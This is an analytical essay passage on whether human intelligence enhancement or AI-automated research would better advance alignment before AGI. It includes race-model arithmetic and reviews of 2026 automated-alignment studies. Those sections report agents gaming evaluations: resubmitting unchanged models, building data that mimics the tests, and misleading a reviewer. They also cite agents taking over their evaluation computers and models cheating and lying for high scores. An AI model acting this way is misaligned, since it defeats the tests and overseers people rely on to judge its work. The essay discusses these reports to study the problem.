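If enhancement sped up both fields equally, the same one would still finish first, but both would finish sooner. If it doubled the pace of both from year 20, AGI would arrive in year 25 instead of year 30, and alignment research would finish in year 40 instead of year 60. The five lost years matter for anything that enhancement doesn't speed up. For example, if governments need 25 years to agree on strict rules for AI and enforce them, they would finish five years before AGI without enhancement, at the same time as AGI if the pace doubled, and after AGI if it tripled.

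Nobody knows the real figures, so the thresholds in the table are less sharp than they look, but a modest advantage for either field could still change the odds considerably. Suppose the best guess is that alignment needs twice as long as AGI, but the true ratio could easily be nearly three times higher or lower (one SD on a logarithmic scale). If enhancement took effect today and sped up both fields equally, alignment would have a 24% chance of finishing first. That chance would rise to 39% if alignment gained 1.5 times as much as capabilities research, and fall to 14% if capabilities research gained 1.5 times as much as alignment.

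The race is even harder if an aligned AI needs the same capabilities advances as a dangerous one, as Benson-Tilsen expects. If some alignment work can't begin until the capabilities work is complete, anyone willing to skip that alignment work will finish earlier, however fast it can be done. Alignment researchers could then finish in time only if the people who reached AGI first were willing to wait.

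### Large-scale engineering and exploratory research

Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* places capabilities research on a spectrum from "Red" to "Blue". He calls the division rough, but it helps show why the two ends would gain differently from enhancement.

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers do | Scale up ideas that already work, in very large training runs | Look for new ideas about how to build intelligence |
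| Main limits | Money, chips and engineering effort | Difficult ideas |
| How enhancement would help | Mostly by bringing in able people, whom pay and status attract | Mostly directly, through better ideas |
| Main danger | The more likely source of a sudden jump in AI abilities at any given time | Brings AGI closer in the long run |
| Regulation | Inspectors can detect a large data centre's chips, power use and heat | Ordinary computers are enough, so regulators can barely detect it or define it |

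If alignment is mostly theory and Red research is mostly large experiments, the previous section's illustrative weights for computing power imply that doubling effective labour would speed up alignment about 1.6 times as much as Red research. This would improve alignment's position against the AI companies' present methods, but by less than the factor of two or four that the race requires. Alignment would gain no more than Blue research, which also depends on ideas, so enhancement would not improve alignment's position against a rival with a new approach and a cheap computer.

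Benson-Tilsen expects Red research to gain more from indirect effects than from direct ones. Success brings investment, which pays for more staff and chips, and AI companies have the money to recruit enhanced people. Companies might also speed up their work for fear that enhanced people would overtake or stop them, and governments might do the same if a rival country was enhancing its citizens. This rush seems the least likely of these effects, at least at first, because few companies plan around people who will start work in 20 years.

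Alignment research can also speed up capabilities research. The physicist and writer Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people) that much alignment work, although well-intentioned, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If alignment research supplied a fifth of all capabilities progress, doubling the pace of alignment research would speed up capabilities research by 20%, even if no enhanced person worked on capabilities. Alignment's gain relative to capabilities would then be 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, instead of 2. Alignment theory that never leads to a better product would have much less of this effect.

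### How well each field uses extra ability

Two fields could receive equally able people and still gain different amounts. Benson-Tilsen gives four reasons why capabilities research would make better use of them:

- **Feedback.** Capabilities researchers can see what works, but he thinks the most important alignment problems will mostly appear only in actual AGI, so experiments on present systems reveal little about them.
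- **Combination.** A new training method works with many network designs and datasets, so one idea leads to others. Alignment ideas often take the form of a constraint that any solution must satisfy, and constraints don't combine so productively.
- **Parallel work.** Many people can pursue separate capabilities projects. In alignment, a newcomer has to understand most of the known constraints before knowing where to look.
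- **Other traits.** Alignment needs more patience, humility and wisdom, which rise less with IQ than technical skill does.

His analogy for parallel work is P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. Computer scientists have proved that whole classes of argument can't settle it, and anyone who doesn't know these results will probably waste years on a doomed approach. He admits he isn't sure this story is accurate even for P versus NP. The point about feedback is easier to defend.

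Benson-Tilsen concludes that capabilities research benefits from many fairly able people, while alignment benefits mainly from a few extremely able ones. If so, widespread enhancement could favour alignment. A 15-point IQ gain for everyone would multiply the number of people above 160 about 43-fold and the number above 130 only sevenfold. If alignment depended on people above 160 and capabilities research could use anyone above 130, alignment's supply of suitable people would grow about six times as much. The advantage would shrink if capabilities research also depended on its most able people, as Blue research probably does.

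In 2013, Muehlhauser expected powerful enhancement to spread through society and speed up economic growth and science in general. This worried him because he leaned towards Yudkowsky's view that faster growth hurts alignment. He considered it one of the two most important points about enhancement, alongside his doubts about philosophical skill.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* objected that a slowdown only delays the result if the proportion of effort going to each kind of work stays the same. Another feared that slow growth would make society more bitter and cutthroat when AGI arrived. A third rejected the argument because it needed many separate claims to be true at once, and put the chance of that below 1%. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event, even a Moon landing, look improbable by listing steps it supposedly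 requires, some of which turn out to be unnecessary.

One commenter argued that if genetic engineers produced many extremely intelligent children in 15 years' time, those children would dominate AI development about 15 years later, and that faster growth made AGI more likely to arrive before then. In the race model, faster growth leaves less capabilities work to do by year *T*, so alignment needs a larger speed-up.

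The blog post *Economic growth and parallelization of work* made a more basic objection. If growth makes each person more productive, one researcher can do in sequence what several people would otherwise have done side by side, so this kind of growth should help work that is hard to divide. The argument fits intelligence enhancement better than economic growth, since enhancement raises what each person can do. In Soares's example, faster thinking still saved time after adding people no longer did.

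Enhancement would therefore be better for alignment than recruitment. Recruiting ten times as many people for both fields could speed up capabilities research almost tenfold without speeding up alignment research. Doubling everyone's speed would double the pace of both, leaving their relative pace unchanged.

### Where enhanced people would work

If only alignment researchers could use enhancement, capabilities research would gain very little. Muehlhauser considered keeping the technology secret for this purpose and thought it would be very hard. He could imagine it working if the method carried, say, a 10% risk of cancer, because a few people devoted to alignment might accept a risk that most AI researchers would not. Benson-Tilsen also assumes everyone would have access. He thinks restricting access would be impractical and ethically fraught, and parents will have their own reasons to want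 healthy and able children.

Far more people now choose capabilities research than alignment, with roughly 620 technical staff in alignment and perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning. In January 2026, Benson-Tilsen observed that people were still going into capabilities research even though warnings about AI risk had become common. Enhanced children would grow up hearing the same warnings and be offered the same salaries.

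If enhanced people divided themselves between alignment and capabilities in today's proportions, both fields would grow by the same percentage. But alignment is so small that a slight shift in their choices would matter. A hundred extra researchers would add 16% to its technical staff and only 0.1% to machine learning as a whole. A programme that produced a few thousand enhanced adults could therefore help alignment much more than capabilities, relative to their sizes, even if most of those adults worked on other things, provided that employers created the jobs and the newcomers chose important problems.

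Nobody yet knows whether higher human intelligence would speed up AI capabilities research as much as alignment research. Benson-Tilsen fears that very able people are drawn to ambitious technical puzzles they can work on alone, which AI research has in abundance. He also suspects that parents who use enhancement early would tend to be unusually confident in technology and to pass that confidence on to their children. He has no data for either concern, and the second would weaken if enhancement became an ordinary part of fertility treatment.

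### Ability without wisdom

Benson-Tilsen compares enhancement that raises IQ alone to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu had made a similar argument about science in general. According to Gordon and Ragonese's *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, they argued that a morally corrupt minority could abuse enhanced abilities, so humanity urgently needs to improve people's morals first. In their view, if a safe way to do so is far off, that is a reason to consider opposing further cognitive enhancement.

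Other philosophers doubt that moral improvement can come first. John Harris objected that waiting would delay life-saving discoveries. Gordon and Ragonese add that waiting would threaten the development of moral enhancement itself, and Fenton argues in *The perils of failing to enhance* that the scientific progress that worries Persson and Savulescu could make large moral improvements possible. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) argues that cognitive and moral enhancement cannot be separated, because thinking well requires certain moral goods.

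These replies work better against a general fear of science than against the fear of AGI. Discoveries that help people become wiser would have to arrive before someone used the same extra ability to build a dangerous system, and an overconfident team could build one without meaning any harm.

### Why enhancement might still reduce the danger

Part of Benson-Tilsen's case for enhancement, published under the name tsvibt, is that good outcomes need more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, it is easier to build a pile of nuclear fuel that melts down than one that produces usable power. He also argues that people who want a large effect of any kind can keep trying until something works, while those who want a safe AGI may get only one attempt and have to rely on theory. Extra intelligence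 should therefore help those seeking safe AGI more.

The argument shows that alignment is harder than building AGI, and so has more work left in the race model, but not that higher intelligence would speed it up more. Smarter researchers may help little with a problem that needs many ideas if they can't tell which of their ideas are right. The argument is strongest if enhancement improves calibration as much as Yudkowsky and Soares hope. It applies less well to Blue research, where people also need rare ideas but can test many of them.

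More intelligent people might also be quicker to see the danger. Benson-Tilsen compares this to the early days of a pandemic, when someone who has played with exponential growth since childhood is immediately afraid on seeing the first thousand cases. He thinks distant and abstract dangers are easy to dismiss, and that greater understanding makes them feel concrete. If many people who were obviously more intelligent than today's AI researchers called AGI lethal, researchers would also find it harder to tell themselves that the critics didn't understand the technology.

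The evidence from current experts is mixed. In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with them for work on neural networks, has dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival. Researchers who see a danger also don't always stop working on AI. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, yet most presumably carried on with their research.

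As more people become able to cause a disaster, each of them also has to be more careful to keep the overall risk from rising. Suppose 20 teams can build a dangerous AGI and each has an independent 5% chance of going ahead recklessly. The chance that at least one does so is 64%. If enhancement tripled the number of capable teams, that chance would rise to 95%. Keeping it at 64% would require each team's chance of recklessness to fall to about 1.7%.

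Benson-Tilsen's third hope is that abundance would weaken the motive to build AGI. People say they want AGI for cures, longer lives and cheap goods, and a world with millions more geniuses could provide many of those. He also speculates that some gifted children turn to AI because school and their classmates treat them badly, and that a richer society would look after them better. He says the share could be 4% or 40%.

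Even with abundance, companies would still want AI workers, which need no sleep or salary. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that another motive for building AI is the enormous power that anyone who could control a superintelligence would have. Abundance would also give AI companies more money to spend. Abundance would probably help most with public opinion, because voters would be more willing to support restrictions on AI if they were already getting new medicines without it.

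### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument starts from the claim that making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the danger.

Bostrom and Ord proposed this test in *The Reversal Test* (2006) to correct for status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They describe a study of Californian electricity customers, some with reliable service and some without, who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the first group and 58% of the second preferred what they already had, and fewer than 6% of either group chose what the other had. Bostrom and Ord suspected that the same bias made people oppose enhancement. Under their test, anyone who thinks that raising some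 quantity would be bad must say whether lowering it would be good. If they say no, they have to explain why the present level is better than those on either side.

They considered four explanations:

- **Evolution.** Natural selection may already have found the best level. But it favoured reproduction on the savanna rather than welfare in a modern society.
- **Transition costs.** Schools and laws would have to adapt. But such costs come once, while the benefits are permanent.
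- **Risk.** Something could go badly wrong. But it could also go unexpectedly well, and abler people could protect humanity from other dangers.
- **Duties only to existing people.** Some philosophers see no moral reason to create people with better lives. But existing people would also benefit from living among abler ones.

A second thought experiment, the double reversal test, combines most of these. A poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and scientists offset it with a permanent enhancement. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this, so Bostrom and Ord argue that we should also accept enhancement when there was never any poison.

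The test is less decisive about AI than about enhancement in general. Most people are sure that lower intelligence would be bad because they think of medicine, government and daily life, but Benson-Tilsen's first step concerns only the danger from AI. Someone who thinks slower technological progress is safer may be mistaken, but can pass the test by answering that a less able population would take longer to build AGI. Muehlhauser was close to this position in 2013. He described reading some economic news with glee and then remembering that he thought it was bad for friendly AI.

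Benson-Tilsen himself gives a reason the status quo may be special. Governments, professions and social norms help restrain dangerous technology, and they have adapted to people of present ability. A rapid change in ability could disrupt that restraint before institutions caught up. Enhanced people might be harder for others to understand, persuade or catch in a lie, and a bitter dispute over enhancement could distract governments from AI. A rapid fall in ability would also be disruptive, so this is a reason to prefer the present level to a rapid change in either direction.

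Bostrom and Ord would count this as a transition cost, but their reply relies on such costs being temporary. If the disruption allowed one company to build a dangerous AGI, the cost would be permanent. The double reversal test doesn't remove this difficulty. People who expect AGI within ten years object to the timing, so they might want the poison to disappear a generation later without wanting to preserve it for ever.

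The test is also less conclusive for very large changes, as Bostrom and Ord note, because a wide range is more likely to contain a best point than a narrow one. Benson-Tilsen's target of seven SDs is such a change. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that opponents can meet its burden of proof in a way they overlooked. The test is a good reason not to assume that the present level is safest, but it can't replace an estimate of which field would gain more.

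In 2013 Muehlhauser also listed a possible benefit that he credited to Carl Shulman, co-author of the paper on embryo selection. Enhancement might make designers' understanding matter more in AI development, relative to hardware and accumulated knowledge, and an AI that its makers understood would presumably be easier to align. Muehlhauser thought the effect was real but probably too small to change the outcome. AI companies can already make progress by scaling up systems they don't fully understand, and the effect would have to outweigh that.

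### Why a halt would have to come first

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid most of the dispute about which field would gain more, because they want governments to shut down frontier AI development before humanity pursues enhancement. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they write that enhancement can't run alongside AI development, because even people much more capable than Einstein probably couldn't solve alignment in time during an arms race. They invite people who dislike enhancement to support a shutdown anyway. Enhancement is only one of several non-AI paths that they think humanity should explore afterwards.

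In the model, a halt stops capabilities progress. The next table keeps the original 60 and 30 years. It assumes that the halt starts now and that enhancement speeds up both fields equally from year 20.

| Speed-up for both fields from year 20 | Year alignment finishes | Shortest halt that lets alignment finish first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 years |
| 2 times | 40 | 25 years |
| 5 times | 28 | 22 years |

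At double the pace, capabilities research needs 15 years after the halt instead of 30, so the halt must last until year 25 to give alignment research until year 40 to finish. Enhancement therefore shortens the halt by only five years, because it speeds up capabilities research too. If governments instead kept the halt in place until alignment was solved, enhancement would shorten it from 60 years to 40.

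These figures assume that a halt stops all capabilities research. Governments could probably close the data centres that Red research needs, but Blue research could continue on ordinary computers. If it continued at a quarter of today's total pace and doubled its speed from year 20, capabilities research would complete only half of its 30 years of work by year 40. If it started at half of today's pace and doubled in the same way, it would reach AGI in year 40, just as alignment finished. A halt might also slow alignment itself, since some experiments need new models. Enhancement makes an incomplete halt more dangerous, so the case for enhancement depends partly on whether regulators can restrain Blue research.

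Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine enhancing people more selectively than Benson-Tilsen does. They describe a carefully chosen team of visibly altruistic people, enhanced slowly and working in an institution with well-designed incentives. They admit that such a team might seize power, but think this would be easier to manage than the motives of a machine. Selection would keep most of the gain within alignment research, though it would not stop other people from using the same methods once they were known.

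In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit, Shulman argued that a pause would have far more effect later, and that an early one, especially if voluntary, could use up the willingness to pause before it was most needed. The race model partly supports him. If both fields run at double speed from year 20, a five-year pause starting today delays AGI by two and a half years, while one starting in year 20 delays it by the full five.

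A late pause works only if people can recognise the right moment and stop in time. It also suits intelligence enhancement only if AGI is far away. If AGI is five years away, the pause has to start within five years and then last about 15 years before the first enhanced researchers begin work.

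## Enhanced researchers compared with AI-assisted researchers

Enhanced researchers would take 15 years or more to arrive, but AI systems already do some research. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and a group of academics published results on how well AI systems do research. Some of the results concern automated alignment research, which AI systems carry out largely by themselves under human direction.

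### Ten alignment failures

The most detailed test came from Anthropic in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. These included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

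The agents worked on each failure in the same way:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five others each proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result, so they couldn't invent a justification afterwards.
3. Another copy of the model read the code and rejected methods that used test questions or copied a stronger model's behaviour.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it.
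5. The five agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

A method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. If a model answered honestly 40% of the time before training and 85% afterwards, the method closed 45 of the missing 60 points, or 75%. Each failure had three to five tests, and a method that made no progress on any one of them scored zero overall. Methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions did not count.

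According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, their best methods also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one test to optimize for, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Their success therefore depended on people having already built several good tests for each failure.

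Anthropic also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, try to align a stronger one, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on the same kind of automated audit that produced these scores. The two models also scored similarly on the Epoch Capabilities Index (156 and 158), so the experiment provides little evidence about aligning a much more capable system.

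### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the failures. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea improved the scores without damaging the model's other abilities.

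On deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. These figures exaggerate the difference, because the 85% is for the best of about 150 attempts, averaged over several runs, while the 20% is the average of six people's proposals. According to the same post, the agents' best method was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal.

Choosing the best of many attempts also inflates the score, because some attempts are lucky. If 150 methods were equally good and the scoring error had an SD of three points, the highest-scoring one would look about eight points better than it was. Unlike the agents, the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people build the tests, agents find promising methods and people then refine those methods.

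The cost difference is clearer. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, less than one researcher earned in eight hours. The $960 excludes the cost of the chips used to train the small models.

Thirty agent runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But the agents mostly refined methods from the published literature, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same known technique. The study is good evidence that AI can search quickly through variations on known methods, but weak evidence that it can find new ones.

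Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only failures people can already measure, and did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training. They add that the strongest researchers at AI companies might have done better than the 28 they hired. Their blog version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, while the paper's title omits "reliably" and refers only to "well-characterized" failures.

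Earlier Anthropic studies reported similar results. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with minimal human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and reported that the agents outperformed human researchers. They also wrote that they have far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. If so, AI agents directly address the shortage of researchers.

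### Research without a score to aim at

Most research questions don't come with a score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes agents that do a wider range of work. By its own measurements, OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its human researchers worked.

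Over six months, people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people set the research priorities. These figures cover all of OpenAI's research and don't separate alignment from capabilities.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents with far less help. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 to answer each question, plus computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results. One paper was about how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, which is close to alignment research.

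The authors gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The literature reviews impressed them, and the agents had completed all the engineering without human help. But the agents quickly abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. They left more than half of their budget unspent and never fundamentally changed their approach. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all of these failures.

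This evidence comes from only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, so the result may soon be out of date. But in mid-2026, the agents lacked research taste, one of the qualities that supporters hope enhancement would improve.

### The two routes side by side

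The table compares the two routes using these results and the illustrations from earlier sections.

| | Enhanced researchers | AI-assisted researchers | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | 15 to 25 years after the first births | Now | Observed for AI; the time children take to grow up for enhancement |
| Number of workers | About 100, if 10,000 children gain 50 points and 1% choose alignment | As many copies as people can afford to run | Usage data from OpenAI; an illustration for enhancement |
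| Speed | Unknown | Beat the best human ideas in 6.4 hours on average | Data from seven tasks for AI; none for enhancement |
| Cost | At least an ordinary salary | About $4 an hour per agent, plus chips for experiments | Data for AI; an assumption for enhancement |
| Ability at the top end | Possibly beyond anyone alive | Below good researchers on open-ended questions in mid-2026 | Two rejected papers for AI; extrapolation for enhancement |
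| Trust in motives | Human motives by default | Cheating in 2.4% of attempts in one study | Data for AI; inference from ordinary people for enhancement |
| Checking results | Colleagues can question them but may not follow their best ideas | Fairly easy where good tests exist, unreliable elsewhere | Data on tasks with tests; reasoning for everything else |

AI assistance is available sooner than enhanced researchers, which is an advantage in the race with capabilities research because the later help arrives, the more it has to speed up alignment. But AI assistance also speeds up capabilities research. Anthropic raised this problem in April 2026 in *Automated Alignment Researchers*, asking whether AI could help alignment researchers as much as it already helps build its own successors. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to become harder to automate, because some failures may appear only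 after an agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow. They worry that capabilities will improve faster because feedback is easier to get. OpenAI also wrote that it can't assume alignment will keep pace.

Running more copies of an agent doesn't add the variety that more people would, and the copies may share the same blind spots. Enhanced people who grew up in the same programme could share blind spots too. In another study, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

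### How far people can trust their motives

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that people come "pre-aligned", because the smartest humans have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else. Enhanced people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as other people, while an AI trained to sound human might be very different internally.

The data on AI motives are mixed. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated the tests, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind in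 their runs.

Human scientists cheat too. In 2009 Daniele Fanelli combined several surveys and found that about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once. The agents cheated in 2.4% of attempts, which is a much worse rate because the survey figure covers whole careers. But rerunning a model in the hope of a lucky result is less serious than inventing data.

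The larger worry is what more capable agents might do. In the November lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that present training methods produce models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalising cheating sometimes teaches the models to cheat more cleverly, and no proposed fix is reliable yet. He cites a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation.

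### Carlsmith's case for automating the work

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a detailed argument for automation in his 2025 essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He focuses on what he calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI system that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. His argument has four steps:

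1. A safe superintelligence could do expert-level alignment research, so building a safe expert-level system is no harder than building a safe superintelligence.
2. If people could build a safe superintelligence unaided, they could therefore build the expert-level system too.
3. With its help, they could finish the job at least as well as they could have done alone, and probably faster.
4. People might also be able to build the expert-level system even if they could never have built a safe superintelligence unaided.

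Automation could therefore succeed wherever unaided people could, and perhaps in other cases too. But this argument is about what is possible rather than what is likely. People who build an expert-level system and wrongly believe it is safe could end up worse off than people who never tried.

Carlsmith accepts that people might fail to build such a system, or that expert-level research might not be enough. The remaining options would then be never to build superintelligence or to use "enhanced human labor". In an earlier essay in the series, he uses this term for both biological enhancement and whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain as software). Both would start with human motives. Unlike biologically enhanced people, emulations could also run fast and in many copies. He supports careful work on enhancement but worries that it would require holding back AI for too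 long.

He adds in a footnote that anyone who thinks even an alignment MVP would fail needs some story about why enhanced people would do better. Supporters of enhancement could offer at least three:

- **Greater ability.** Enhanced people might have ideas that no living expert could reach. No data exist on people that able, and an expert-level AI might also help to build a more able successor.
- **Better judgement.** Enhanced people might be better at recognising their own mistakes. This would matter a great deal, but several of the biases that affect researchers barely change with ability in the existing data.
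- **Safer motives.** People could trust enhanced researchers more than AI. This is the best-supported of the three, but it is a reason to doubt that anyone could build a *safe* expert-level system, not a reason to think that its research would fall short.

### Whether people could check the answers

Yudkowsky and Soares object to asking AI to solve alignment. In *Why would making humans smarter help?* they write that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would have to be smart enough to be dangerous. They also argue that people have no known correct answers for training an AI to do alignment research and cannot check whether its proposals are safe.

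Carlsmith replies to the first objection that an expert-level system would be much less capable than a superintelligence and might not need long-term goals of its own if each copy did a limited task. In 2025 he thought existing models were very unlikely to be scheming, meaning secretly working to gain power, and that the first expert-level systems might not scheme either. Christiano's account of models that cheat for high scores weakens this reply, but a model that cheats on a test isn't necessarily pursuing power.

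Carlsmith's answer to the second objection depends on the kind of research. He distinguishes three kinds by how people judge them:

- **Work with a score.** Anthropic's study of the ten failures is an example. People can check it cheaply, provided that the tests measure what matters.
- **Ordinary empirical science.** People judge whether an experiment was sound and make predictions that they can test. The questions that Kirgis and colleagues set are of this kind.
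- **Conceptual research.** People can only think and argue about it, as they do in philosophy. Some alignment theory is of this kind, and so is any overall case that a future system will be safe.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, also separates empirical from conceptual research. He adds a third type, directly making a particular AI system more aligned, as Sonnet 5 did with the early version of Opus 4.8. He thinks the types differ in how much damage a subtly misaligned research system could do.

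Carlsmith expects that people can check automated empirical work about as well as they check work in other sciences. Researchers could then use large amounts of this empirical work to develop ways of checking conceptual research, such as having AI systems debate each other or examining a model's internal workings. Even Yudkowsky, whom he quotes, accepts that people can verify interpretability results.

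*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automating alignment research could fail even if no AI sabotages it. Alignment research includes vague tasks that people struggle to supervise, so its results could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Researchers would then be confident that they had succeeded, which would be worse than finding no solution, because people who know they have failed can stop.

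More research doesn't solve this problem. In the earlier calculation, a proposal that an error-prone reviewer accepted had only a 4% chance of working, however many proposals AI systems produced. That chance would be lower if the AI systems learned what the reviewer liked.

AI reviewers might help, but the evidence is unclear. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, they raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but buried them among minor ones. Both papers they reviewed were bad, so the study could not show whether they would have recognised a good one.

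The checking problem also applies to enhanced researchers. Yudkowsky has complained that for ten years people haven't been able to tell whether he or Christiano is right about alignment, even though both are honest. Governments and funders would face the same difficulty if two enhanced researchers disagreed about a theory nobody else could follow. They would have more reason to believe both were trying to help, but they would still have to decide which was right.

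### Whether the routes compete or combine

Enhanced people could be most useful for judging the large volume of research that AI would generate, if they accepted far fewer faulty proposals than present reviewers do. This assumes that enhancement improves judgement of proposals that nobody can test, which is the least certain part of the case for enhancement.

AI could also make enhancement arrive sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares write that carefully targeted AI for biotechnology might help. But in an interview that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky thought that even using a very smart AI to find ways to make adults smarter would probably be fatal. Less capable systems might still speed up the search for useful genes, but children with those genes would take just as long to grow up. AI would save much more time if it found a method that worked in adults.

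The two routes conflict over how long AI development should continue. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop frontier AI before pursuing enhancement, while automated alignment research improves mainly because AI companies keep building better models. A halt in 2026 would leave alignment researchers with AI that can improve scores on known failures but can't reliably carry out an open-ended project. Enhanced researchers would still benefit from this AI because it could run their experiments cheaply.

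Money is a smaller source of conflict. Enhancement needs biologists and fertility clinics, while automated research needs chips and machine learning engineers, so a funder could support both without much competition for staff.

### What AI progress in 2026 changes

Faster AI progress makes enhancement less likely to arrive in time. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Even if it missed that target by ten years, its system would start work about 16 years before the fast-learning child in the earlier illustration, who is born in 2030. Christiano expects AI capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research.

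Suppose that enhancement solves alignment only if the world has 25 years before AGI (a 40% chance), alignment is still unsolved by then (80%), and enhanced researchers can solve it (25%). Enhancement then has an 8% chance of making the difference. If progress in 2026 halved the chance of having 25 years, the 8% would fall to 4%. If a treaty raised the chance of having 25 years to 60%, the 8% would rise to 12%. Better AI might also lower the 80%, because AI-assisted researchers would have had 25 years to work on the problem.

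Progress in 2026 has also made good judgement more valuable. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks in research. These currently include choosing problems and deciding which results to believe. People with exceptional talent for these tasks are more valuable when each can direct dozens of agents, but for the next 20 years or so nearly all of them will be people who are already alive.

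The same progress has led some insiders to call for a slowdown. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later if necessary. A slowdown of a few years would give AI-assisted researchers more time, but enhancement would need one lasting decades.
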